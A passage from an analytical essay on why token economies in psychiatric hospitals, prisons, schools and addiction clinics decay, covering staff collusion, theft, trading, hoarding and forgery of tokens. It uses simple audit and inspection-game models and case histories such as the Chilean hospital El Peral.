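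Some recipients have more control than others. Numbers help, because forty patients who stop working together can close the laundry, while one is only a nuisance. Skinner thought that people a controller affects in the same way tend to act together, even without much organisation. Skill also helps, because an aide has more to fear from someone who knows the rules and can write a convincing complaint. A recipient with money can offer favours, and one with a persistent relative or a friendly journalist can go over the aide's head. If the claim is right, a scheme should decay as its recipients gain any of these advantages.

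This would create a problem for treatment. Ayllon and Azrin wanted apathetic patients to become active, and Holland wanted to teach people to read, write and manage their own behaviour. A programme that succeeds at this also makes its recipients better able to resist it.

The word "always" is the weakest part of the claim. The eight patients at Anna who did little except eat and sleep had almost no way to reward or frighten an aide. The scheme at Draper stayed fairly orderly, but it is weaker evidence against the claim than it seems, because the men there were free to transfer out and Skinner counted leaving as a form of countercontrol.

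### A small model of detection, audit and leverage

A little algebra makes the claim more precise. The model is only an illustration, and its numbers come from no real ward or prison.

Suppose a token is worth v to a recipient, and the target behaviour costs him an effort of c. Honest work leaves him with v − c. Gaming costs him g, which might be the trouble of copying a token or hiding a mess. Staff detect the gaming with probability q, and if they do, he loses the token and pays a fine F. On average, gaming leaves him with (1 − q)v − qF − g. Honest work is at least as good when:

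q(v + F) + g ≥ c

With v = 10, F = 5, g = 1 and c = 4, the left-hand side is 15q + 1, so staff must detect at least 20% of gaming. The design view concentrates on the terms other than q. If the designer makes gaming troublesome enough to raise g from 1 to 4, staff don't need to detect any of it. Raising the fine from 5 to 15 helps less, since staff must still detect at least 12%.

Raising a token's value can make gaming easier or harder to deter, depending on whether the person is willing to do the work. Someone who is willing receives v whether he works or cheats successfully, so a higher v mainly gives him more to lose if he is caught. A man who finds the work so unpleasant that c is 12 would not do it for a token worth 10. He chooses between gaming and doing nothing, and gaming is the better choice until staff detect 60% of it. If the designer raises the token's value, but not enough to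 make the work worthwhile for him, he becomes even harder to deter.

So far q has been a fixed number, as it might be if a machine did the inspecting. In a token economy it depends on whether the staff report what they see. Let h be what recipients can offer an officer for a false score, or inflict on him for an honest one. The designer audits a share a of the scores, and a false score that comes to light costs the officer P. He scores honestly when:

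aP ≥ h

With P = 20, the designer must audit 15% of scores if h is 3 and 45% if h is 9. At h = 24 no audit rate is high enough, because the officer would rather accept even a certain penalty than face the recipients. An early form of this calculation appears in *Science and Human Behavior*, where Skinner wrote that a bribe measures the economic value of a given chance of punishment, which corresponds to aP here.

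A single recipient would rarely pay as much as 24. To someone who would otherwise have worked, a false score is worth only the effort it saves, which is 4 in this example. But if the officer risks only one penalty for the whole morning's scores, six recipients can offer him 24 between them. The value of a false score doesn't limit threats in the same way, since a beating can harm the officer far more than the score benefits the man who arranges the beating.

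The two conditions also affect each other. Suppose honest officers notice 40% of gaming, but half the officers have stopped reporting it. The overall detection rate is then 20%, just enough to deter gaming. If one more officer stops reporting, gaming becomes the better choice for every recipient with these payoffs, and each of them has a reason to keep the officers lenient. That raises h, which leads more officers to stop reporting, so a scheme could run well for years and then fail within weeks.

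The same collapse can start without any action by the recipients. If h stays at 3 but the designer is busy elsewhere and lets audits fall from 15% to 10%, the officer does better by scoring falsely. A critic would need to know that the auditing had not changed before blaming a scheme's failure on the recipients' growing power.

The model leaves out conscience, pride in the work and dislike of cheats, which would lead many officers to score honestly even without audits. These motives help an officer withstand more pressure, but added pressure still pushes him toward dishonest scoring.

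### Inspection games and Tirole's supervisor

The recipient's condition belongs to a family of models called inspection games, which mathematicians developed in the 1960s for arms-control treaties. One player decides whether to break a rule, and the other decides whether to check. If the inspector always checks, nobody cheats and he wastes money on the checks. If he then stops checking, cheating becomes worthwhile again. In equilibrium, both players act unpredictably. With the numbers above, the inspector checks 20% of the time, assuming a check always catches a cheat. The other player cheats just often enough to make checking worthwhile, which is 10% of the time if a check costs the inspector 1 and catching a cheat is worth 10 to him.

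In this equilibrium, a heavier fine leads the inspector to check less often, but cheating stays at 10%. The staff at Draper had been finding few violations when they stopped using the shuffled cards, which may be why they stopped.

The closest parallel to the officer's condition is a model of collusion that the economist Jean Tirole published in 1986 in *Hierarchies and Bureaucracies*. An owner hires a supervisor to watch a worker. The supervisor sometimes gets proof of how productive the worker is and sometimes learns nothing. He can hide proof but cannot invent it. A productive worker is willing to pay the supervisor to hide the proof, because he can then pass off light effort as his best. To prevent this deal, the owner has to pay the supervisor at least as much for the proof as the worker would pay to hide it. The owner can also change the worker's contract so that the worker gains less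 by hiding his ability, which limits the bribe he can afford.

In a token economy, the designer corresponds to the owner, the officer to the supervisor and the recipient to the worker. Modest rewards protect the honesty of the scorers, because nobody will pay much for a false score. A designer can also pay for honesty as well as punish dishonesty. If an officer receives a bonus R for each failure he reports, he scores honestly when aP + R ≥ h. When h is 24, a bonus of 14 makes an audit rate of 50% sufficient, whereas no rate was sufficient without the bonus.

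But Tirole's worker can only offer bribes, while prisoners can also threaten an officer, and the harm they threaten may outweigh any bonus the designer can afford. Unlike Tirole's supervisor, an officer can invent a failure as easily as he can hide one. If the designer pays him for every bed he fails, he has a reason to fail well-made beds.

### Complaints that keep staff honest

The main objection to the claim that a scheme decays as its recipients gain power is that they can use that power to correct scores as well as distort them. A man whose well-made bed has just failed inspection is the person most likely to notice the mistake and object. If forty men on a wing can complain, the designer has forty unpaid people checking the scores.

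Skinner would have agreed with much of this. In *About Behaviorism* (1974), in a passage reproduced in the blog post *question of control* (2012), he wrote that little or nothing happens about mistreatment until somebody introduces countercontrol from outside, as lawyers later did through the courts. An essay in extracts from the B. F. Skinner Foundation (2023) lists children, the aged, prisoners and psychotics among those who suffer such mistreatment. Skinner did not think kind feelings would protect them, and he described caring as first of all a matter of acting. In the 1953 book he had explained human rights as a way of talking about the countercontrol that governed people exercise.

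Too little countercontrol can therefore also ruin a token economy. An aide who withholds tokens patients have earned breaks the contingency between behavior and reward, as does one who gives out unearned tokens.

One more condition extends the model to cover this. Suppose an officer gains k by scoring harshly, perhaps because he can fail a row of beds without inspecting them. If complaints expose a share b of harsh scores, on top of those that audits find, he scores fairly when (a + b)P ≥ k. With P at 20, k at 6 and audits at 15%, he expects to lose only 3 by scoring harshly, so he still gains from it. If complaints expose another 15%, his expected loss rises to 6 and he scores fairly.

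Recipients have much less reason to complain about tokens they did not deserve than about tokens they were wrongly denied. Other recipients might complain, particularly if they have to compete for a limited number of rewards, but prisoners tend to treat informers badly. Giving recipients more power should therefore lead to fewer harsh scores and more lenient ones. This might make the scores more accurate on a ward of silent, long-stay patients, where an aide can ignore a made bed and nobody will mention it. It would probably make them less accurate in a prison where the officers already avoid confrontation.

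The effect of a right to complain also depends on the supervisor who hears the complaint. If she checks the bed, complaints threaten mainly unfair officers. If she only wants fewer complaints, she will blame the officer whether or not the bed was made, so a man who left his bed unmade can threaten the officer as effectively as one who made it. The right to complain then adds mostly to h, even though the written rules may be the same.

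## The view that schemes fail from the organisation's side

People who explain failure from the organisation's side think most token economies failed for lack of staff, training or time. A supervisor, for example, can check a disputed bed only if the hospital has hired and trained her and she has time to visit the ward. They regard patients' tricks as a nuisance that competent staff can handle, and they expect a badly run scheme to collapse even if every patient is honest.

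The best argument for this view is the amount of dull work a token economy needs. At El Peral, a psychiatric hospital outside Santiago in Chile, a scheme covered eight kinds of behaviour, from shaving to paid jobs, on a ward of 150 patients. Scoring every patient once a day on each kind would take 1,200 judgements a day, including Sundays and holidays. For each one, an aide has to watch the patient, remember the criterion and respond at once. If she skips a few, probably nobody will notice that day. The scheme can also fail for ordinary reasons, such as an aide leaving and nobody training her replacement, or the shop running out of cigarettes when nobody has the authority to buy more. Gaming, by contrast, takes initiative, which many long-stay patients had largely lost.

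### What British programmes reported

In *Token economy systems*, the psychologists Hall and Baker (1973) sent a questionnaire to token economy programmes in Britain and drew attention to a relatively high rate of breakdown. Only about eight programmes were known in Britain and Ireland, so a few failures would have been enough to make the rate look high.

They sorted the reasons into five groups:

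- Programmes selected their patients badly or did not select them at all.
- Hospitals chose and trained nurses and other ward staff poorly.
- Nobody had defined what the supervising psychologist was supposed to do.
- Administrators cooperated poorly, and communication with them was poor.
- People in the surrounding community actively interfered.

Gaming by patients is not among the five groups, but Hall and Baker might not have learned of it. A questionnaire about a programme normally goes to the people who run it, and they know the ward partly through records that gaming makes inaccurate. Some gaming could also be included in the five groups under another name. A "badly selected" patient might have been shrewd enough to get his cigarettes elsewhere, and patients might have taught a "badly trained" nurse to give tokens for unmade beds. Even the interference from outside could be countercontrol,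 if the patients' relatives were behind it.

Large-scale theft or forgery would have been harder to miss. The shop would have run short of stock or taken in more tokens than staff had handed out, and someone whose programme had collapsed for that reason would surely have mentioned it. The survey is therefore fair evidence that crude cheating rarely destroyed British schemes, though it reveals little about quiet pressure on nurses.

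Breakdown in Hall and Baker's sense is also slightly different from gaming. If the aides on a ward give patients tokens for unmade beds for ten years, the scheme has not broken down in that sense, because it is still running, even though the tokens no longer depend on making the bed.

### Staff whom the designer does not employ

N. Dickon Reppucci and J. Terry Saunders came to similar conclusions after working in a Connecticut training school for delinquent boys. In *Social Psychology of Behavior Modification* (1974), they described eight problems that psychologists face in real institutions but hardly notice in laboratories. These included bureaucratic constraints, outside pressure, scarce resources and technical language that put staff off.

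The problem they called "two populations" matters most for gaming. The psychologist wants to change the boys, but he has to change the staff first, and he seldom controls what the staff are working for, because other people decide their pay, shifts and promotion.

This weakens the assumption, in the model of audits and penalties, that the designer can impose the penalty P or pay the bonus R. A visiting psychologist often can do neither. If P is close to zero, an audit finds false scores without discouraging them. A threat from a prisoner would then be enough to make an officer stop scoring honestly, but so would a sore back or a long shift.

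### The token economy at El Peral

El Peral opened in 1928 as a farm colony for patients whom the national asylum considered beyond recovery. *Psychiatric Experiments with "Community" Under Dictatorship and Authoritarianism* (Montenegro, 2024), an oral history of the hospital, reports that after the military coup of 1973 the authorities cut its staff from 450 to fewer than 250, for more than 1,000 patients. A former employee told Araya Ibacache and Leyton Robinson that more than 60 patients died of cold in the winter of 1974 (*Conductismo y cambio social*, 2021).

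The psychiatrist Juan Marconi ran community mental health programmes in southern Santiago until the new regime dismantled them. In 1976, under an agreement between El Peral and the University of Chile, he recruited Luis Montesinos, a young psychologist who as a student had written a critical translation of Ayllon and Azrin's book. They hoped to discharge two thirds of El Peral's 1,200 residents.

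The programme at El Peral had very little money. In *Intervención conductual en pacientes psiquiátricos crónicos del Hospital Sanatorio El Peral*, Montesinos (2018) recalls a television appeal that sent viewers to a discount sale at a supermarket, where the crowd grew so impatient that the police stepped in. A priest at a secondary school pledged that his class would pay one aide's wages for a year.

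The team started with 31 patients on Ward 10, which they considered the worst in the hospital, and soon included all 150. Before they could reward anyone for shaving or eating properly, they had to supply razors and spoons. They first gave goods as rewards, then switched to tokens, which patients could exchange for cigarettes and personal items in a shop, or for a choice of room or time in the television room.

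Montesinos organised the work as a pyramid of five levels. A psychologist at the top trained the professionals below him, such as social workers and occupational therapists. On the third level, aides rewarded patients and supervised the more capable ones, who formed the fourth level. The patients most in need of help formed the fifth. Giving some patients a role in the treatment could have allowed collusion, but none appears in the published accounts. Those accounts come from designers and staff, however. When Montenegro looked for patients who had lived at El Peral in the 1980s, he heard that most had died or were too frail for an interview.

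Many of the aides distrusted the scheme. The hospital had first hired local farm workers, their children had inherited the jobs, and the families had intermarried. A social worker who has written about the hospital's history told Montenegro that this group effectively controlled the hospital because the doctors went home after their shifts. The older workers believed that patients could not improve, an attitude a secretary summed up as "This is black, and it will be black until the end".

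The nurses had a different objection. Alejandro Riveros, who was trained to run the programme, said that when a patient wet the bed, an alarm went off and the nurses had to wake him and wash him in cold water as punishment, in a place where winter nights fell below freezing. Riveros said that this led to pneumonia and some deaths, and that the nurses would not accept it. If he is right, the staff who departed from the designer's rules were protecting the patients, and better supervision of the nurses would have made things worse.

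Montesinos recalls that by 1978 he had recruited new aides and persuaded some of the most reluctant ones, and that within a year of the programme's start, similar programmes were running on every ward. Results outside the hospital are harder to establish. Marconi wrote that 17 of 20 trained patients had gone to live with relatives, but Montesinos puts the number of discharges at seven and says the team never learned what became of those patients.

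The scheme ended abruptly late in 1978. Montesinos blames irreconcilable differences with the hospital's management, and in an earlier interview he called the problem political and ideological, not technical. A film about the programme, made with his participation, suggests that the psychologists fell out with the psychiatrists who ran the hospital just as the scheme was about to expand to 4,000 chronic patients across the country. Marconi thought the dictatorship had become suspicious and shut it down. These explanations are compatible, and all come from people on the losing side, none of whom blames the patients.

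The professionals who knew the method resigned together. An acting director then halted most of the remaining rehabilitation work, in 1979 according to Araya Ibacache and Leyton Robinson and after March 1980 according to Montenegro. Nobody phased out the tokens. A 1980 thesis quoted by Araya Ibacache and Leyton Robinson describes patients who still behaved as the scheme required and had collected 5,000 points or more, although the hospital no longer gave them anything to spend the points on.

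### The town that replaced it

The next permanent director, Cristian Wulf, turned much of the long-stay section into what he called a Protected Commune, a pretend town inside the hospital grounds. Paths got street names and wards became districts. The town had a chapel, a council and departments such as recreation and waste, and Riveros became its mayor. Nobody expected the patients to leave, so the staff no longer had to train them or measure their progress.

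The commune lasted about a decade, compared with two years for the token economy, and Montenegro attributes part of its appeal to how little it asked of the workers. It rewarded the aides for much the same work as before, while the token economy had tried to change what they did all day. The commune also put non-professional staff in charge of the districts. One nursing assistant remembered Wulf asking after his wife and bringing milk and food to employees who had none, and said that workers react to how their bosses treat them.

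An arrangement that suits the staff can last a long time without treating anybody, so the commune's long life does not show that it was good for the patients. A psychiatrist who trained there said that the hospital had paid for it by withholding the patients' disability pensions. Another remembered cages and padlocks for the patients with the most serious behavioural problems, whom the commune left out.

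El Peral is an extreme case, because almost any ambitious programme might have failed in a hospital so short of resources under a military government. But the regime alone cannot explain the failure. Montesinos mentions a similar scheme at Putaendo, another Chilean psychiatric hospital under the same dictatorship, which covered the whole institution and lasted a long time. Marconi's reputation may have drawn more of the regime's attention to El Peral. Relations with the local management are another plausible explanation, but Montesinos gives too little detail about Putaendo to test it.

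### Why hospitals gave the method up

The decline in the United States and Western Europe was slower, and Liberman attributes it to several causes in *The Token Economy*. Many clinicians had trained in theories that traced abnormal behaviour to conflicts within the mind, and they disliked the approach. Keeping staff consistent took unusual managerial skill. Tight budgets and inflexible bureaucracies made it hard to provide individual rewards and carefully arranged wards. When hospitals discharged their long-stay patients, the token schemes did not continue outside, because a designer cannot easily control what people earn and buy in an open setting.

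Shirley Glynn had given a broadly similar explanation in *Token Economy Approaches for Psychiatric Patients* (1990), where she also pointed to legal challenges. In 1995 the psychologist Patrick Corrigan tried to revive interest with *Use of a token economy with seriously mentally ill patients*. He answered seven common criticisms, none of which was that patients cheat. Critics said that token economies did not work, that their benefits did not carry over to other settings, that they left no room for individual treatment plans, and that they were humiliating, abusive, impractical and irrelevant to 1990s treatment. Corrigan thought many of these complaints rested on misconceptions.

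The later writers' agreement is weaker evidence than it seems. They were explaining why hospitals stopped using token economies, and a hospital that discharges its long-stay patients will close its token ward whether or not anyone games the tokens. All three also thought the method worked, so it was natural for them to blame outside obstacles for its decline. Their complaint about inconsistent staff is the most relevant to gaming, but it does not explain why the staff were inconsistent. They may have been tired or badly trained, or the patients may have worn them down.

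Hospitals may also have lost less than these writers believed. *A controlled evaluation of token economy procedures with chronic schizophrenic patients* (Hall, Baker and Hutchinson, 1977) divided 18 patients into three matched groups. One stayed on its own ward without the treatment. The other two moved to a token ward, where staff gave both groups praise and feedback for appropriate behaviour. One of these groups had to earn its tokens, and the other received the same number regardless of behaviour. Earned tokens worked better at first, but the advantage disappeared over 15 months, and the instructions given to the nurses may have mattered more.

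With so few patients, the experiment could have missed a modest effect, and its result conflicts with those at Anna and Draper. But those studies did not compare the token ward with one that offered everything except tokens. If attention and feedback produce much of the benefit, the organisation's role matters even more, because a hospital could keep its tokens perfectly secure and still lose that benefit when its nurses stopped paying attention. Baker (1988), in *Token economy in a hospital rehabilitation system*, later reported that a clinical programme on the ward had done better than the earlier research programmes there, but asked whether other structured programmes should replace token economies for long-stay patients.

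### Where the three explanations part company

On the organisational view, a badly managed scheme will break down even where its recipients have little power. El Peral is consistent with this. Its patients had no money, few visitors and no way to frighten an aide, yet the scheme collapsed within about two years. The case shows that a scheme can fail without powerful recipients. It can also fail without a loophole, since the points at El Peral became worthless although nobody copied or stole them. Recipients' power may still cause decay in other schemes, because schemes can fail for more than one reason.

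The view also predicts that a scheme will keep working even when recipients have power, as long as supervision stays good. This prediction is the more demanding test, because believers in countercontrol would expect the scheme to weaken at least somewhat under those conditions. Draper comes close to testing it, but the men could leave and the stakes were low. A convincing case would need recipients with influence, a reward worth fighting for and supervisors who kept checking for years.

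The direction of scoring errors may be easier to observe. Pressure from recipients should make staff score more leniently, whereas neglect can cause errors in either direction. A tired aide may give everyone tokens without looking, or give out none because the tokens are in a locked office. If staff make both kinds of error when supervision lapses, pressure from recipients is unlikely to be the main cause.

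Supervision and recipients' power affect each other, which complicates any such test. A designer can easily supervise a ward of silent patients, because few of them dispute a score, whereas organised prisoners may wear a supervisor down with complaints until she stops visiting. Someone studying the prison scheme after its collapse might blame the organisation for poor supervision that the prisoners had caused.

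## How often tokens were stolen, traded or forged

Knowing how often recipients cheated would make it easier to choose between the three explanations, but very few people who ran token economies kept count. Instead, they published single incidents, and precautions that suggest earlier ones. Other writers described what they feared recipients might do. The clearest measured rate comes from a scheme, decades after the ward at Anna, that paid pregnant women in England to stop smoking.

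### Theft and trade on the wards

In 1972 the psychologists Alan Kazdin and Richard Bootzin reviewed the token economies published by then and mentioned a few ways people had got round the rules, including stealing tokens. The remedy they cited, from Lachenmeyer (1969), was to mark the tokens so that a thief could not pass off somebody else's as his own. This evidence is second-hand and doesn't show how many tokens were stolen. But marking tokens and checking them at the shop is tedious, and staff would hardly have bothered unless theft had already caused trouble or seemed very likely to.

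Theft breaks the link between work and reward for the victim as well as the thief. The victim loses tokens she worked for, and if this happens often enough, she has little reason to keep working.

Marked tokens protect their owner only if the shopkeeper checks the marks. Even then, a stronger patient can force the owner to shop for him. She spends her own tokens, staff record an ordinary purchase, and she gives him the cigarettes afterwards. Marking may therefore turn some theft into extortion, which is worse for the victim and harder for staff to see.

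Kazdin and Bootzin also cited a 1968 report by the psychiatrist Robert Liberman that a patient had obtained goods from other patients in return for sex. This fits the definition of gaming, because the patient got the goods without doing what the scheme rewarded. It may also have been sexual exploitation. Token wards deliberately restricted ordinary comforts, and a patient who could not or would not earn them had little else to trade. It is unknown whether this patient felt free to refuse. A designer who treated this only as a loophole might have fined a victim. Marking the tokens would not have prevented the exchange, since the patients were trading goods, and the buyers may have earned theirs honestly.

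A thief or an extortionist needs power over other recipients, not over the staff. A ward can therefore have a serious problem with theft even when its patients as a group have almost no power, and the weakest patients suffer most from the theft.

### Five hundred stolen tickets

*Underground market, Stealing and Selling of Reward Tickets*, an undated post by PBIS World Creator on a website for teachers, describes a school where pupils stole more than 500 reward tickets in the first year. PBIS stands for Positive Behavioral Interventions and Supports, an approach in which schools reward pupils for meeting stated expectations. Staff gave out printed tickets, which pupils could exchange up to once a week for rewards such as sweets, toys or an ice cream party. Teachers kept stacks of tickets on their desks, and two offices held spares. Pupils also took some of the sweets, and began trading and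 selling tickets to one another. The trade spread quickly, though not to everyone.

The post reads like a first-hand report, but it is anonymous. It does not include the number of tickets pupils had earned, so the 500 could have been a small fraction of the total or most of it.

These pupils stole from the people who issued the tickets. Tickets taken from a teacher's desk add to the number in circulation, while tickets stolen from a classmate don't. If staff award 1,000 tickets and pupils bring 1,500 to the shop, the school has to buy more sweets, raise the price of each sweet or run out. If it raises prices, pupils who behaved well get less for the same behaviour. The extra tickets also make this sort of theft easier to detect, because someone can compare the number awarded with the number spent, though this won't detect theft between pupils.

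Two replies on the same page, posted under the same account name, suggested having a teacher sign each ticket before a pupil could spend it. This makes blank tickets worthless to a thief unless the thief forges the signature, but it does not stop pupils from selling signed tickets. The second reply reported that adding the pupil's name to each ticket had curbed the trade in another district. It also suggested keeping all the totals in one spreadsheet and banning anyone caught stealing or trading tickets from the scheme for a month.

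The black market proved that pupils wanted the tickets, which the first reply described as somewhat reassuring. But once tickets are for sale, the scheme has the least influence over the pupils with the most money from home.

### Why saving can weaken a scheme

Many recipients who neither stole nor sold their tokens saved a large number of them. They had earned every token, so this wasn't gaming. As the researchers at Draper realised, hoarding can still weaken a scheme, because people can live on their savings instead of earning more. It also leaves more tokens for others to steal.

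Suppose a patient earns 50 tokens a week and spends 40. After twelve weeks she has saved 120 tokens, enough to live on for three weeks without earning any more. After a year, she can live on her savings for about three months.

John Atthowe and Leonard Krasner, who ran a token ward at a veterans' hospital in Palo Alto, California, dealt with hoarding by devaluing tokens, so patients who held on to them lost part of their savings. If the patient in the example saves 40 tokens in each four-week month, and tokens then lose a quarter of their value, her savings just before each devaluation approach 160 tokens, or one month's spending. At that point, the quarter she loses equals the 40 she adds. If tokens lose half their value each month, the limit is 80, or two weeks' spending. She would probably save even less in practice, since devaluation gives her a reason to spend.

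A patient whose tokens lose value at the end of the month can still save by buying cigarettes, which keep their value, and trading them later to other patients for favours or tokens. Devaluation could then reduce hoarding in the ward's accounts while encouraging trade outside them. Patients at Draper could get around the limit on balances in the same way.

In *An experimental analysis of economic balance, savings and wages in a token economy* (1973), the Australian psychologist Robin Winkler studied how patients on a psychiatric ward responded when the balance between their earnings and their spending changed. They did less of what earned tokens when their savings had built up, and more when their savings had run down. How strongly tokens motivate a patient therefore depends on how many the patient already has, as well as on what the tokens buy. A designer who sees work declining on a ward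 may suspect cheating when the cause is that patients have built up savings.

Savings also complicate the effect of higher wages. If a job's pay rises from five tokens to ten, a patient has a reason to work longer because each hour earns more. But she can also stop earlier, since she earns the 40 tokens she needs each week in half the time. Economists expect both effects when ordinary wages rise, and the second is stronger when there is little else to buy. Unless the designer also raises prices or adds attractive goods to the shop, higher pay may mainly increase savings.

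Rules against saving also discourage a useful skill. According to Montenegro, staff at El Peral wanted patients to learn to manage money, among other skills for life outside, and the hospital set up its mock shop partly to teach this. A patient who saves tokens for something expensive is practising that skill. Devaluing tokens teaches her to spend quickly, which encourages her to keep earning them through tasks such as making her bed but prepares her poorly for paying rent.

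### From tokens to accounts

Theft, trade and hoarding are easier to control if wealth is held in a record that staff keep. In *The Use of a Credit Card in a Token Economy* (1970), Lehrer, Schiff and Kris described a psychiatric ward that replaced tokens with a credit card for each patient. Purchases on such a card are charged to the patient's account, so a thief would have to impersonate her to use it. The designer can also limit her balance without a search for hidden tokens. The cheque accounts at Draper worked on the same principle.

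Accounts also show who bought what, whereas a box of loose tokens at the end of the day shows only how much the shop has sold. If an account shows that a patient who has never smoked buys two packs of cigarettes every day, she is probably supplying somebody else, perhaps under threat.

Ordinary prisons issued their own money because cash made it easier to bribe officers and to escape, according to *Prison Tokens, Coupons and Scrip of the United States and Canada*, a catalogue for collectors (Hewey and Delaney, 2020). Prisoners used it to buy snacks, tobacco, writing paper and similar goods. This was not a token economy, since they did not have to earn the money through target behaviour. The tokens reduced bribery and hindered escapes, but prisoners still used them for gambling, contraband and extortion. Prisons responded by limiting how much each prisoner could hold, and some used coupon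 books, punch cards or credit slips instead. The catalogue summarises the experience of many institutions but gives no rates, so it supports the claim that such trade was common without showing how common.

As at Draper, accounts did not stop people from trading the goods they bought or prevent false scores from being recorded.

### Few forgeries and many warnings

A guide from Athabasca University advises designers to choose tokens that are hard to steal or counterfeit. Its list of tokens used in research, taken from a 1977 book by Kazdin, includes poker chips, foreign coins, tickets and holes punched in a card. Several of these would be easy to forge. Poker chips wouldn't even need forging, because a visitor could buy them in a shop and give them to a patient. The guide also suggests that staff initial a card whenever they add or remove points, so that its owner, a hypothetical person called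 "Joe", can't alter it.

Warnings like these are much easier to find than recorded forgeries. The tickets traded on the school's black market were genuine, and the prison catalogue's list of inmates' misuses of tokens includes gambling and extortion but not copying. Some patients or pupils may have made false tokens, but designers seem to have given forgery more attention than the recorded cases alone would justify.

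Some institutions seem to have worried less about forgery. Atmore Prison Farm in Alabama issued plastic discs, red for one cent, blue for five and yellow for fifty. Hewey and Delaney note that the printing wore off quickly, so many surviving discs are almost blank except for a ring of dots pressed into the plastic. *The Effects of a DRO and Self-Monitoring Program on Prisoners* describes the tokens used in the Italian prison where men reported on their own conduct. They were blue stickers with a smiley face, which the men collected on boards in their cells. Anyone who could get similar stickers could have added one, but staff handed the stickers out each evening, so they could have noticed a board with too many.

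Forgery is probably rare because it is more trouble than other ways of getting tokens. A forger needs materials, some skill and a place to work unseen, and if the shopkeeper notices a bad token, everyone will start checking. A pupil who can take real tickets from a desk doesn't need to photocopy them. Forgery could become more common if tokens were harder to steal or the rewards were larger.

### Paying people to stay off drugs

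Contingency management applies the same principle to addiction. Clinics give vouchers, credits or prizes to people who attend treatment or show that they have stayed off a drug. The stakes are often higher than on a token ward. Recipients usually live at home, where no attendant can watch them, so the clinic has to rely on evidence such as a urine sample, a breath test or a bank statement.

Ierfino, Mantzari and colleagues (2015) measured cheating directly in *Financial incentives for smoking cessation in pregnancy*. An English hospital had offered shopping vouchers to pregnant smokers, and 239 women enrolled. The researchers tested urine and saliva for cotinine, which the body makes from nicotine. Cotinine remains detectable for several days, while the carbon monoxide measured by a breath test largely clears within a day, so testing for cotinine can reveal smoking that a breath test misses.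 They found no evidence that women had posed as smokers to join the scheme. To get vouchers, ten of the women (4%) had falsely claimed at least once that they had stopped smoking.

Only 143 of the women tried to stop, and a woman who never claimed success had nothing to falsify. The ten women the tests caught cheating were 7% of those 143. By delivery 48 women had stopped, so there was about one known cheat for every five women who succeeded. Some of the ten may also have stopped for part of the pregnancy, and the tests could have missed other cheats. Even so, the honest women clearly outnumbered those caught, although the scheme offered real money to people who mostly had little of it. Cheating might be more common in a scheme without laboratory tests, since the women would have less reason to expect discovery.

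Clients of drug clinics can cheat in more elaborate ways, by diluting a urine sample or bringing in somebody else's. Clinics respond by watching clients provide the sample, checking its temperature or measuring how concentrated it is. These precautions are good evidence that people have tried to cheat, but they don't show how often.

Results after payments end are an indirect check on cheating. If people had passed their drug tests only by cheating, the difference in abstinence between paid and unpaid participants should disappear once the payments stopped. *Gambling treatment service providers' views about contingency management* (Dorey, Christensen and colleagues, 2022) cites a meta-analysis that followed drug users for up to a year after payments stopped. The odds of abstinence were 22% higher among those who had been in contingency management (95% confidence interval 1% to 44%), so some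 of the abstinence was probably real. But a few lasting recoveries could produce a difference this small even if many other clients had faked their tests.

Clients can also sell vouchers they earned by staying off cocaine and use the money to buy cocaine. Clinics have often paid in vouchers instead of cash to prevent this, but a client who can sell a voucher for most of its face value is nearly as free to buy drugs as one paid in cash. Trials that pay in cash therefore indicate the most harm resale could do. In *Contingency management for cocaine treatment: Cash vs. vouchers* (2014), Festinger and colleagues found no increase in drug use among clients paid in cash. This suggests that selling vouchers does less damage than clinics feared, though it doesn't show how many vouchers people sell.

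### What gambling therapists fear

People who treat gamblers worry even more about cheating, because their clients' problem is about money. Dorey and colleagues interviewed 30 people who worked in British gambling services. Fifteen feared that clients would sell their rewards to gamble, and one thought they "would sell a sofa to get money to gamble". Twenty-one thought it would be hard to prove that somebody had not gambled, and 17 said they would expect deception from people with gambling problems.

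They said a client might show the clinic one bank account and gamble from another, use a prepaid card or PayPal, ask a friend to place the bets, or forge the bank statement. Some also feared that other people would force clients to hand over what they had earned, a risk that marked tokens also create on a ward. Eight thought clients would talk less openly about relapses if a reward depended on not having had one. Even clients who never meant to cheat might do this, because someone who relapses on Saturday and wants help on Monday has to choose between getting help and getting the voucher.

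These numbers don't measure how often people cheated. Twenty-three of the 30 participants had no experience of using incentives, and half had worked with gamblers for two years or less. The researchers asked them about the strengths and weaknesses of an imaginary scheme that relied on bank statements, so it isn't surprising that many mentioned forged or incomplete statements. Dorey and colleagues warn that the numbers do not represent gambling practitioners as a whole, and they leave open whether manipulation happens in practice.

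An early trial in rural Canada, run by one of the same researchers, was designed to make it harder to cheat and easier to admit a relapse. It recruited 54 gamblers and offered half of them credits worth up to 450 Canadian dollars over twelve weeks for attending online therapy and providing evidence that they had not gambled. Participants could submit bank statements, and a family member could also confirm that they had not gambled. The credits grew with each successful week and dropped to the starting level after a failure, so participants would normally lose more by admitting a relapse later in the trial. But three weeks without gambling restored the earlier level, so an honest participant could recover fairly quickly. First analyses suggested that the payments improved both attendance and abstinence. If participants hid some of their gambling, the improvement in abstinence is partly false,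 but attendance is much harder to fake.

### Reading reports by designers

Designers wrote most of the published reports, and they had more reason to report cheating they had managed to stop. A designer who had just invented a marked token, for example, could describe a theft to show why it was needed. The published cases may therefore be mainly the ones that were solved, which would make cheating look easier to stop than it was.

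Reports will make theft look more common, relative to trade, than it was, because staff could notice theft more easily. A theft victim may complain, but two patients who trade tokens for cigarettes both get what they wanted and have no reason to tell an attendant. Forgery is somewhere between the two in how easily staff notice it, since a shopkeeper can spot a strange token, or the till can hold more tokens than the staff have issued, without anyone complaining.

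The scarcity of reported forgeries is informative only if designers usually reported forgery when it happened. If forgery occurred in 11 programmes, a tenth of Liberman's figure of 110, and each had a one in five chance of describing it in print, the chance that none did would be about 9%. If each had a one in twenty chance, that would rise to 57%. One in twenty is plausible, given how few of the studies in the review cited by *Reward Prediction-Error Fidelity* described their main procedures fully.

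A ward could have measured some of this with little effort. Staff could have counted the tokens they issued and compared that number with the total the shop had received and patients still held. A higher total would have revealed forgery or theft from the supply. To detect trade between patients, staff would have had to compare what each patient earned with what she spent. Accounts and credit cards made that comparison possible for tokens, but somebody would still have had to watch the corridor or ask the patients to learn about cigarettes exchanged after the shop closed.

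## Whether recipients inflate scores when they keep them

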